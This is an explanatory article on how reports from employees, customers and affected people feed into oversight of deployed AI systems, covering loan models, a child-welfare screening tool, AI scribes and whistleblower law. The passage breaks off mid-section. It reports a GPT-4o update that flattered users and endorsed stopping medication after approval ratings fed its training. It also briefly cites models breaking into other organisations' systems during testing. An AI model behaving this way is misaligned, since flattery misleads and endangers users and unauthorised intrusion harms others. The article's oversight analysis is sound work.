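# Stakeholder reports as an input to AI oversight: how employees, customers and affected groups signal problems with deployed systems

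## What affected people can tell an overseer that system logs cannot

Stakeholder sensing means collecting signals about a deployed AI system from the people who work with it, use it or are affected by it, as one input to monitoring. The phrase is a descriptive label, not an established term. Researchers and regulators speak of user feedback, complaints, appeals, incident reports or audits, depending on the channel. All of these are reports, meaning deliberate statements by a person that a system may have gone wrong. The other main source of information about a running system is telemetry, the data the system automatically records about its operation, such as logs, error rates and response times.

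Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications. The model estimates income from bank statements, and it underestimates the income of people who earn irregular amounts from several employers. As a result, the bank refuses some applicants who would have repaid a loan. The bank's technical team sees nothing odd, because the service is running and responds quickly, the approval rate is the same as last year, and borrowers are repaying their loans. The refused applicants know what they earn, so they know that the stated reason for the refusal is false. A loan officer who has turned away three care workers this month, all with steady incomes and no debts, has begun to wonder whether something is wrong.

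### Why telemetry misses the fault

The repayment figures look healthy because they cover only the applicants the model approved. Suppose 10,000 people apply, the model approves 6,000, and 180 of those default, a rate of 3%. To detect the fault, the bank would need to know what share of the applicants who would have repaid were refused. It can't calculate that share, because the 4,000 refused applicants never got a loan to repay. The default rate is 3% whether 40 of them would have repaid or 1,400.

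Missing outcomes like these are a general problem in monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-4, lists as a barrier the lack of good "ground truth", meaning records of the correct answer against which to check an output. It cites research that finds such labels "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" after deployment. The bank could in principle obtain the missing outcomes by approving a small random share of the applicants the model would reject and tracking how many repay. But defaults would cost the bank money, and it has little reason to run the experiment until somebody suspects the model.

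The bank also has no record of much of the harm, such as a refused applicant borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate or losing the flat. NIST's *Measure*, a chapter of voluntary guidance on evaluating AI systems, says more generally that many outcomes "may not be visible or recognizable" to those who build and run a system, and that they may need to hear about them directly from users and affected groups.

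Affected people can also report failures that nobody thought to measure. In the third week of April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples in which it encouraged people to stop taking their medication or endorsed conspiracy theories, and by April 29 OpenAI had withdrawn the update. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) partly attributes the failure to foresee this to the variety of ways in which people use such a model, which makes its failures hard to anticipate. Users had no metric for the problem either, but they could see that the conversations were wrong.

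Better telemetry could close part of this gap. Anthropic's tool Clio clusters chat transcripts to find patterns of use that nobody was looking for, and participants in NIST's workshops thought that organisations underuse the telemetry they already have. But a cluster of transcripts shows what people asked and what answers they got, not whether the answers hurt them afterwards. Rao and colleagues also note that Clio cannot determine what a user intended by a request.

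### Who sees what

Employees see many cases, each alongside the system's recommendation. A loan officer knows what an ordinary application from a care worker looks like, so she notices a run of strange refusals. If the bank lets her override recommendations, her overrides leave a record of her disagreement even if she never complains. She does not see what happens to applicants after they leave the branch.

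Customers see whether the output served their purpose. A person who asks a chatbot about a tax form knows a single case in detail, while a hospital that buys software to draft notes from doctors' appointments can gather the experience of hundreds of staff.

People affected by a system they never use often see only its consequences. A patient, for example, may not read the note that the software drafted. Dai and colleagues envisage, among other reports, one from a person whose partner has been called a "chosen one" by a chatbot for two weeks. The partner may see nothing to complain about, and the person who notices the harm may never have used the chatbot.

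These groups overlap. A loan applicant, for example, is a prospective customer of the bank and is affected by the model's output, but only the loan officer uses the model. The term "affected person" therefore covers anyone for whom a system's output has consequences, whether or not they use the system.

### From harm to action

What these people know does not reach an overseer by itself. A signal has to get through eight steps, and it can fail at any of them. In the bank's case they run like this:

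1. Harm: the model refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it.
2. Noticing: she realises that the refusal was a mistake, and does not take it as a fair verdict on her finances.
3. Attribution: she suspects the model, as opposed to the loan officer, a typing error or the credit bureau.
4. Knowing a channel: she finds out that the bank, a regulator or some other body accepts reports about such decisions.
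5. Reporting: she decides that writing is worth the time and the risk.
6. Intake: somebody reads the report, understands it and files it as a possible fault in the model, not as one more disappointed applicant.
7. Aggregation: somebody puts it next to other reports about the same model.
8. Action: a person with authority over the model investigates and, if need be, changes it.

Some reports are lost at each step, and the losses multiply. In an example with invented rates, a bank's model wrongly refuses 400 applicants. Half of them notice, 50 of those 200 suspect the model, 20 of those know where to write, and 10 write. If the ten reports go to ten different branches, each manager sees one unhappy applicant and no one at the bank sees a pattern.

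An empty inbox is therefore ambiguous, because it can result from either a harmless system or a broken chain. The ten who write may also differ systematically from the 390 who do not, which would make their reports a biased sample. The steps also don't have to happen strictly in the order listed. Dai and colleagues cite a study of user-led testing in which participants were unsure whether to call an algorithm's behaviour harmful without knowing how it had treated others. Publishing reports might help other people recognise their own cases, but it might also change what they report. The size of both effects is still unknown.

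### Aggregated individual reporting

In their position paper, Dai and colleagues propose the fullest design for the later steps, aggregated individual reporting (AIR). An AIR mechanism collects individual reports about one system, combines them over time into an evaluation, and ties certain results to action. Members of the affected population may submit reports. An administrator runs the channel and decides how broadly to define the evaluated system and the affected population.

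Members of the affected population report specific experiences with the system. The administrator aggregates these reports as they come in, to describe the system's behaviour in fine detail as well as count complaints. Certain findings, if the reports support them, lead the administrator to act.

In their loan example, which is also hypothetical, a nonprofit is the administrator and everyone who applies to "Bank X" is the affected population. Applicants submit demographic details and a claim of possible discrimination. The nonprofit looks for a subgroup that is disproportionately harmed, such as Black applicants in good financial health whom the bank rejects more often than others. Statistical testing determines how many reports are needed to establish such a pattern. Once the pattern is established, the nonprofit begins to gather evidence for a legal case.

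Who runs a reporting channel largely determines what can happen after a report. A first-party administrator also operates the AI system, as OpenAI would if it ran such a channel for ChatGPT. It knows when it shipped each update, can pull more data to check a report, and can fix the fault or go back to an earlier version. It can also define the channel's scope narrowly enough to exclude awkward reports, or look at the results and do nothing.

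A second-party administrator is an organisation that uses someone else's system. Dai and colleagues take their example from earlier research with a hospital system that collected clinicians' comments on the note-drafting AI scribe described above, along with the drafts and the clinicians' edits. The hospital does not own the product, but it can pass its findings to the vendor and tell its own clinicians where to be careful.

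A third-party administrator, such as a government agency or a nonprofit, has almost no information beyond the reports and cannot alter the system, so it has to rely on the press or the law for leverage. Funding is another weakness, since many such projects depend on foundations, and some shut down. The browser extension UberCheats, for example, once attracted praise but no longer exists.

The bank could quickly confirm the fault in the loan model by comparing the incomes the model recorded with the applicants' payslips, but it has the least to gain from publishing the result. The nonprofit, which has good reason to investigate, has no access to the files.

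So far AIR is a proposal that has rarely been tried in AI. Dai and colleagues know of no public mechanism for AI systems in mainstream use that meets their definition. Their established example is VAERS, the US system for reporting adverse events after vaccination, in which officials look for vaccines and symptoms that appear together unusually often.

### Incident databases and flaw disclosure

Two more familiar kinds of collection resemble AIR but would do little for the refused applicants. The first is the incident database. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a public catalogue that then held over 750 incidents, which its editors had drawn from more than 3,000 third-party reports. An incident is an event in which any AI system has allegedly harmed someone or nearly done so. Most entries in such collections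 begin as news stories, so they are useful for seeing what goes wrong across the field but poor for describing how one system behaves. Dai and colleagues point to an entry on the New Orleans police, who had used banned facial-recognition software. The harm lay in the decision to use it, and the entry records no particular failure of the software.

The bank's refusals would probably enter such a database only after a journalist had found them. One workshop participant quoted by Rao and colleagues complained about this dependence on news coverage. Even then, 400 refusals might become a single entry. Paeth and colleagues call this the problem of multiplicity, and one proposal for their database is to file repeats as "variants" of a known incident. An overseer also cannot tell from the number of entries which system is worse. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026)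 points out that a system may have a higher count because it is more harmful or because it is more widely deployed.

Incident databases can include harms that individual reports cannot reveal. Some harms are spread so thinly over thousands of people that no single person could observe them. Paeth and colleagues give the example of recommendation algorithms that amplify misinformation. No reporting form would solve this problem, because the people affected would not notice the harm.

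Flaw disclosure, the other related practice, comes from computer security, where outsiders who find a weakness report it to the vendor under agreed rules. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) summarises a proposal by researchers at Stanford, MIT and a dozen other institutions to bring this practice to AI. They want a standard report form, legal protection for people who test systems in good faith, and a Disclosure Coordination Center to track known flaws and what developers do about them. They say that people who find a flaw now either email the developer, where the report gets lost, or shame the company on social media.

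Flaw disclosure suits a fault that one person can demonstrate. A refused applicant can demonstrate very little, because a single unjust refusal is compatible with a model that works well for nearly everyone, and the fault shows only in the pattern across many cases. Dai and colleagues therefore treat flaw disclosure as individual reporting that neither aggregates reports nor ties them to action. They would still reuse much of its infrastructure for aggregated individual reporting (AIR), and a good report form seems useful there too.

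### Reports within monitoring practice

Monitoring specialists already count reports as a source of information, though a minor one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three kinds of data used to monitor the most advanced systems: how others integrate and use a model, how it is used within particular applications, and its impacts and incidents. User feedback channels fall under the second kind, along with activity logs.

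Rao and colleagues divide the field more finely, into six categories of monitoring, based on three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The last column below shows how each category applies to the bank's model.

| Category | Guiding question in NIST AI 800-4 | What a report could add at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Evidence that a particular refusal was wrong |
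| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Little; the logs already show outages |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | Staff doubts about the reasons the model gives |
| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Word that someone has applied in another person's name |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | A claim of unlawful discrimination |
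| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Accounts of a neighbourhood that can no longer borrow |

Human factors produced the widest range of difficulties and took up a larger share of what workshop participants said than of the published literature. Rao and colleagues read this gap as a possible sign of neglect. One participant thought the field was paying too little attention to the feedback loop between people and systems. Another expected most people to ignore automated requests for feedback, such as pop-up surveys, and only unhappy people to answer. Participants also did not know where to report odd behaviour by a model, as opposed to an ordinary security hole, or what would happen after someone found an anomaly. These are practitioners' accounts, and nobody measured how common the problems are. They are consistent with the complaint in *Designing the Future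 of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) that thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect a lot of feedback, but that it is too coarse to capture safety or bias problems.

Earlier provisions on feedback appear in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which organisations may adopt voluntarily. Its central part, the *AI RMF Core* (2023), sets out desired outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under GOVERN 5.1, an organisation has policies and practices to "collect, consider, prioritize, and integrate feedback" from people outside the team that developed or deployed a system, about its potential impacts on individuals and society. Under MAP 5.2, it has staff and practices for engaging regularly with relevant parties and integrating their feedback on positive, negative and unanticipated impacts. Under MEASURE 3.3, the most demanding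 of the three, end users and impacted communities have processes to "report problems and appeal system outcomes", and the organisation integrates those processes into its metrics for evaluating the system.

If the bank had followed MEASURE 3.3, all ten reports would have gone to one place and counted in the assessment of the model. NIST's guidance on that provision also suggests measuring how many people give feedback and how many know they can, which would at least show the bank where reports were being lost. None of these provisions sets a level of complaint at which an operator must act, but AIR would. NIST is now revising the framework, after the White House told it in the July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The list of references to remove does not include feedback.

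*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found that the published safety policies of some of the largest developers describe user reporting channels and anonymous ways for employees to escalate concerns. Some also describe "bug bounties" that reward outsiders for reports. The analysis relies on public documents, so it cannot show how companies treat warnings from employees.

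## How employees signal problems with AI systems

An employee who doubts an AI system can override its output in the case at hand, tell someone inside the organisation, or tell someone outside it. An override takes seconds and usually carries little risk, while an employee who reports to a regulator can lose her job. Overrides are therefore likely to be the most common of these signals, but they are hard to interpret.

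### Overrides at a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which calls about possible child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a risk model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It uses administrative records to estimate, for each child in a call, the chance that the child will be placed in care away from home and the chance of another call about the child. It converts these estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest. A score of 18 or more for placement away from home produces a "mandatory screen-in", though a worker may still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

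After the launch, a fault in the database queries fed false zeros into the model, and workers saw some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made. Their data cover 11,802 calls. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate, since workers had no choice about those. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly so. Some recalculated scores differed from correct originals because the county's information about a family changes as a case develops.

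The workers clearly used the tool. Before its launch they had sent for investigation 58% of the cases it would have flagged as mandatory, and afterwards they sent 71%. But they also overrode it, declining to send 34% of all the cases that showed the flag on screen and 43% of those that showed it by mistake.

They did better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose recalculated score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. The investigations supported these decisions. In that range, social workers accepted for services more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, but only 15% of the others.

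De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could still hear the call and look up the family's history in the county's database, which held the correct information. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed. The study is retrospective and could not test either explanation. It also does not show whether people who have only ever worked with the score would do as well.

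For an overseer who sees only the override log, the figures are less encouraging. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an overridden flag is mistaken is

P(mistaken | override) = P(override | mistaken) × P(mistaken) / P(override) = (0.43 / 0.34) × P(mistaken) ≈ 1.26 × P(mistaken).

If 10% of all flags were mistaken, about 13% of overridden flags would be mistaken. A reviewer who checked overridden cases would therefore find mistaken flags only slightly more often than one who checked flagged cases at random.

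The log would also omit the corrections the workers were best at making. Only the decision to drop a flagged case needed a supervisor's approval. A worker who investigated a family with a middling score had no recommendation to override, so nothing marked her decision as disagreement with the tool. The workers seem to have corrected many individual cases without recognising the fault behind them. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, although they might equally have trusted the display and stopped checking the original records.

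### Why an override log is ambiguous

An override may mean that the model is wrong, or that the employee had to consider something the model does not measure. In Allegheny County, the score estimates only the risk of a further call or a placement in the following months, but the worker must also weigh the county's resources, any recent investigation and what the caller has just said.

Employees are sometimes wrong to override a system. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Alex Albright's research on bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones. A developer who treated those overrides as corrections and retrained the model on them would build the judges' disparity into it. In Allegheny County, by contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers' adherence to the tool made racial disparities worse.

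Employees can also override a system out of habit. People who have seen an algorithm make a mistake tend to stop relying on it, even when it is more accurate than they are, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Automation bias is the opposite tendency, to follow a recommendation despite having evidence that it is wrong. Complex tasks and time pressure may make this bias worse. A low override rate is therefore as hard to interpret as a high one, because it could mean that the model is good or that employees are too tired to question it.

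A log is more useful if it records the employee's reason and the inputs the model used. In the loan example, a note that "income on payslip is higher than income in model" would identify the fault, which a bare override would not. Later outcomes are of limited help because the county learns what an investigation found only for the families it investigated, and the bank learns about repayment only from the applicants it approved.

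### Comments on an AI scribe

Employees can explain what went wrong in written comments. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed comments that physicians in a large US hospital system had typed into Abridge, an app that drafts notes from appointments. Jessica Dai led both this research and the AIR proposal, which draws its second-party example from it. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 physicians used Abridge in 50,123 appointments. They left 467 comments, fewer than one per hundred appointments, and all the comments came from 55 of the physicians.

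The researchers grouped the comments using software that turns each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then clusters comments with similar numbers. The first run mixed safety problems with requests for different formatting. It also set aside 148 comments as noise, although some clearly described safety problems. The researchers then read the clusters, removed 77 comments unrelated to safety, and ran the software again on the remaining 390.

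The largest of the eight clusters, with 72 comments, concerned medication. Physicians reported misspelled drug names, wrong doses and tapering instructions that lacked the necessary detail. Another 59 comments described missing or poor records of discussions, such as those about the risks and benefits of an operation. Physicians reported in 37 comments that the app had confused who said what, who was in the room or what earlier diagnoses a patient had. Some physicians reported that it had invented conditions their patients did not have.

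These counts do not measure how often each error occurs. A cluster of 67 comments about sleep medicine appears to come largely from one specialist, so it does not show that the app is worse at sleep medicine than at other specialties. The most prolific physician submitted 151 comments, almost a third of the total. Dividing the 72 medication comments by the number of appointments gives 0.14%, but this is a poor estimate of the medication error rate because a physician who spots a wrong dose can correct the note without submitting a comment. Dai, Huang and colleagues therefore treat the comments as signals that safety problems exist and make no claim about the absolute risk.

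As at the hotline, people may fix an error without reporting it. The edit histories that Dai and colleagues include in their AIR example would capture these corrections, but someone would still have to separate substantive changes, such as a corrected dose, from changes in punctuation. An error that the physician overlooks would not appear in either the comments or the edits.

The hospital also surveyed users of several scribe products and analysed 428 responses from 279 physicians. Some found the notes accurate, with fewer errors than when they typed while listening. Others reported wrong immunisation records and fabricated examination findings. The researchers want further study before anyone quantifies the risk, partly because of the favourable answers.

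Their longer-term aim is an automated system that identifies safety signals as comments arrive. They also recommend a feedback form that directs physicians towards safety, since much of the feedback they received was about other things. It is still unclear whether US rules treat AI scribes as medical devices, so a hospital has good reason to collect reports of such errors itself.

### Why staff stay silent

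Many employees would not tell a manager that the system she bought is faulty, which takes more courage than typing a comment into an app.

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees in industries such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with their bosses. The most common subject was the poor performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% mentioned, followed by problems with the organisation's processes or performance, which 35% mentioned. A faulty AI system would most naturally fall into the second category.

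Their fears were mostly social. Thirty per cent feared that others would see them as troublemakers or complainers, and 27.5% feared damage to relationships they relied on. A quarter thought speaking up would change nothing, and 22.5% feared punishment such as losing their job or a promotion. Many also mentioned their junior position or lack of experience.

Twenty-six of the 34 believed that colleagues also knew about the issue and felt just as uncomfortable raising it. A man at an electronics firm said that all his colleagues were frustrated by a system that did not work properly, but nobody in the Texas office responded. A manager there who counted formal complaints could have believed that the system worked.

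The interviews took place long before today's AI systems, and the sample is small. The researchers recruited participants from part-time MBA classes after describing the study's subject, which may have attracted people with relevant experiences to report. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to any particular workforce. The reasons are more useful because they suggest what a reporting channel has to provide.

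Anonymity protects employees from punishment and a bad reputation, at least when the details of the report don't identify them. It doesn't help people who expect no response. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* summarises later research that found a sense of powerlessness plays a key part in silence, based on a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees across many industries. An organisation probably needs both to hide the names of staff who report problems and to tell staff what it did with their last report, because the two measures address different obstacles. Employees also learn from what happens to their colleagues, so one ignored warning can discourage others from reporting. Outside AI, aviation has long let pilots report confidentially to a body that does not employ them, and staff warnings about Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare-debt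 scheme, show that speaking up does not guarantee action.

### Report volume and later lawsuits

Formal hotlines provide many more reports. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after a run of accounting scandals, requires US public companies to have internal reporting systems. These systems typically record the alleged conduct, how the reporter learned of it and whether management was involved. Managers can then open the report, investigate and record an outcome.

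In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) examined nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 of these companies. Of these reports, 54.9% concerned matters such as discrimination, harassment and breaches of personnel policy. Only 0.7% concerned accounting, although it was the reason for the legal requirement. The researchers could not see the text of the reports, so they could not tell how many concerned software.

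Stubben and Welch tested whether firms with more reports later face more lawsuits and fines, because reports mainly reflect the number of problems in a firm, or fewer, because reports let managers deal with problems early. They found that a higher volume of reports went with fewer and smaller government fines and with fewer and less costly material lawsuits.

*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), which describes an earlier version of the analysis, reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's use of its internal whistleblowing system was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9% less in settlements the following year. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. The researchers found no evidence that firms with busier hotlines also had more employees reporting them to regulators.

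Firms with more reports tend to face fewer lawsuits, which is some evidence that the reports themselves help. If the severity of a firm's problems drove both, reports and lawsuits should rise together. But good management could also explain the pattern, because a well-run firm is likely to publicise its hotline and to give people fewer reasons to sue. There is a hint of this in the 2018 summary, where larger companies in a subsample used their hotlines less if they had weaker corporate governance.

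Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) found a similar link in lawsuits under the False Claims Act, a US law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government. Whistleblowers reported internally before contacting regulators in only half of the cases, and less often where the firm's governance was weak. Firms with weak governance were also less likely to begin an internal investigation and more likely to retaliate. The number of reports may therefore partly reflect whether employees expect a fair hearing. To isolate the effect of the reports, a company could publicise its reporting channel at randomly chosen branches and compare later outcomes there with those at other branches.

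The result does not prove cause, but it is a good argument against aiming for zero reports, which a firm can achieve by not telling employees that the reporting system exists. NAVEX Global (2018), which sells such systems and supplied the researchers' data, published an article in which compliance officers described executives whose stated goal was zero reports.

Suppose a bank opens a channel for staff to report doubts about its loan model and receives thirty reports in the first month. Loan officers may have had those doubts for a year, so the reports do not mean that the model has suddenly got worse. The same number in the week after a model update would be more worrying if the channel had already been open for years.

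### Disclosure outside the organisation

When the internal channel fails, an employee can go to a regulator or, as a last resort, to the public. Her risk depends heavily on where she works and for whom. In the European Union, the main rule is a single sentence in the AI Act that applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87*). This protection took effect on 2 August 2026.

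The Directive covers anyone who learned of a suspected breach through work, including contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff. Koivula and Koch explain how the Directive works in a guide on the Act for the Future of Life Institute's website. Organisations with 50 or more employees must run an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. An employee may go straight to a national authority instead. She may go public only under certain conditions, for example if earlier reports led to no adequate action or the danger is imminent. If her employer then dismisses or demotes her, the employer must show that the report was not the reason.

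The EU Whistleblower Directive can protect a loan officer who reports that a model underestimates irregular incomes, even if she turns out to be wrong. She needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and that it pointed to a breach. But the Directive protects reports of unlawful conduct, and a model can make serious errors without breaking the law. She would therefore have to connect her suspicion to a duty in the AI Act, or to another area the Directive covers, such as data or consumer protection.

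Koivula and Koch also point to weaknesses. National versions of the Directive differ, and in 2024 the European Commission found fault with several countries' protection against retaliation. When they wrote, it was also unclear whether the rules cover risks that arise only from a company's internal use of its own model. That gap could matter a good deal. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) cites two recent cases in which models broke into other organisations' systems during testing. One involved an OpenAI model and the other involved three Anthropic models. In such cases, staff may know what happened well before anyone outside does.

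### The AI Office's anonymous tool

The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces some of the Act, opened its own whistleblower tool in late November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The Office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within fourteen whether the case falls within its powers, and gives feedback on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Until August 2026, confidentiality was the main safeguard for people reporting breaches of the Act, because the Directive's protection against retaliation did not yet automatically apply to them.

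The tool is narrower than the Directive. The Commission's page describes the tool as a channel for people professionally connected to providers of general-purpose AI models, or of AI systems that the Office supervises. Another Commission page also includes people connected to "deployers", the Act's term for organisations that use AI systems. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, from the Latvian central bank, Latvijas Banka, includes deployers too, but only where the Office directly supervises the system. Those systems are mainly ones built by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model, or built into a very large online platform or search engine.

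On that account, a bank employee could probably use the reporting tool if the bank's chatbot came from the company that developed the underlying model. A colleague with doubts about a specialist vendor's credit model would normally have to use the bank's internal channel or go to a national authority. Members of the public have a separate complaints tool, which is not anonymous.

### United States: SB 53, New York and Congress

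California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids companies that develop the most powerful models from retaliating against certain employees who warn the authorities or their own managers. Any of these developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an internal process for anonymous reports, send the reporter monthly updates, and inform officers and directors at least quarterly.

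The law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes many of the developer's own staff. Their reports must concern a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by reference to events such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm from a loan model that refuses care workers falls far below that threshold.

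In 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James issued an alert inviting workers who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through her office's secure portal. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the laws under which she could act include New York's existing data-security law and, from January 2027, the RAISE Act, which will require large AI developers to disclose their safety measures and promptly report incidents. The portal gives her office information it can use to open a case, but the invitation does not itself give workers new protection against dismissal.

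Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would forbid retaliation against employees and contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations of federal law involving AI.

The table sets out how the four existing arrangements treat the two groups of staff.

| Law or channel | Staff of AI developers | Staff of organisations that use AI |
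|---|---|---|
| EU Whistleblower Directive, through Article 87 | Covered for suspected breaches of the AI Act | Covered where the employer has duties under the Act |
| AI Office whistleblower tool | Covered at providers of general-purpose models and of systems the Office supervises | Covered only for systems the Office supervises, according to Latvijas Banka |
| California SB 53 | Safety-risk staff of frontier developers | Not covered |
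| New York Attorney General's portal | Invited to report | Not named in the invitation, unless the employer is itself an AI company |

The two American arrangements are aimed at people who build AI, but the people who use it are the first to notice many of its faults. A loan officer in California who reported a problem with her bank's model would have to rely on general employment and anti-discrimination law for protection, and she might need a lawyer to tell her whether it covered her.

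## What customers' ratings, complaints and public posts reveal

Customers risk less than employees when they criticise an AI system, so whether they do it depends more on the effort involved and what they hope to get. Clicking a thumbs-down button takes a second and records that one person disliked one answer. A complaint takes longer to write and normally describes a problem, because the customer wants it put right. An appeal goes further and asks the organisation to change a particular decision. A public post shows what somebody thought other people would want to read, which may be a serious fault, a joke or a story about how well the product works.

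### How ratings helped to cause the GPT-4o fault

Ratings are easy to collect and turn into a number, which makes them attractive for training as well as monitoring. OpenAI used them for both in the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, others whether users like it, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward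 signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much the ratings contributed.

The mechanism is plausible, because people often like an answer that agrees with them. Rare disasters also barely change an average. Suppose users rate 100,000 answers, 100 of them to people who want to stop taking their medication. If all 100 people switched from thumbs-up to thumbs-down, the approval rate would fall by a tenth of a percentage point, and a slightly warmer tone in the other answers could easily make up for it. In practice, some of the 100 would probably approve of being told what they hoped to hear.

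OpenAI used ratings again when it decided whether to launch the update. It gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, and looked at thumbs data, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These users seemed to like the new version, but this was weak reassurance because a model trained towards approval should do well on a test of approval. The automated evaluations also looked good. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy.

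OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, and some of them warned that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the model's good metrics than to their unease, which it later called the wrong decision.

### How users exposed it

According to OpenAI, the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Dai and colleagues' AIR proposal puts the start slightly earlier. Staff watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted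 less than a week, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

Dai and colleagues found posts from those days in which users complained of worse performance on quantitative tasks, and others that showed the model endorsing the belief that the earth is flat. Many people gave the model absurd prompts or monologues by unsavoury fictional characters to see what it would praise, and some tried to provoke a dangerous answer. A post by someone who succeeded in provoking one proves that the failure is possible, but it is little evidence of how often the failure happens to people who aren't looking for it.

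Dai and colleagues consider this unstructured feedback essential to the withdrawal. OpenAI's accounts are less specific. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanks everyone who spoke up, and in the second it mentions user feedback as one of the things staff were watching. Neither explanation separates the effect of public posts from that of private reports or OpenAI's own data. Still, approval ratings, including the thumbs data, had helped to produce the fault and get it through testing, whereas people who wrote in their own words could say what was wrong with an answer that many users would have liked.

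OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead of short-term reactions, which may help with flattery that soon becomes tiresome but would do less for a person who comes to depend on a flattering chatbot and stays satisfied for months.

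### Faults that spread online and faults that do not

Sycophancy was unusually easy to discover through social media. It appeared to affect nearly everyone, so a person who saw a post about it could open ChatGPT and get her own example within a minute. The examples were also funny or alarming, which gave people a reason to share them.

The faults in the earlier examples lack these advantages. A refused loan applicant has a letter that gives a false reason, but a stranger cannot reproduce her case by typing a prompt. When an AI scribe leaves out a tapering instruction, the note looks ordinary to everyone except the physician, who could not post it without revealing a patient's private information. Dai and colleagues point out more generally that some failures affect only a small share of users and do not fit into a popular post. An overseer who relies on social media will therefore tend to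 hear about faults that are widespread and easy to demonstrate, whether or not they are severe.

### Three years of posts on r/ChatGPT

Researchers can learn more from public posts by reading them in bulk than by waiting for one to go viral. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit, which opened a day after ChatGPT. Their data cover December 2022 to November 2025 and contain 137,154 posts by 89,346 users. They left out deleted posts, posts by moderators, and posts with fewer than ten words or fewer than two comments.

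The researchers drew their categories from the posts instead of starting with a list of harms. As in the scribe study, software first turned each post into numbers. A sparse autoencoder, a neural network that describes each text by a few features from a larger set, then learned 128 features and matched each post with up to four. A language model described each feature in words, such as "using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy". The researchers discarded 42 features that were generic or rare, or that concerned images, video or product releases. The language model labelled every post for the remaining 86 features three times, and the majority answer counted.

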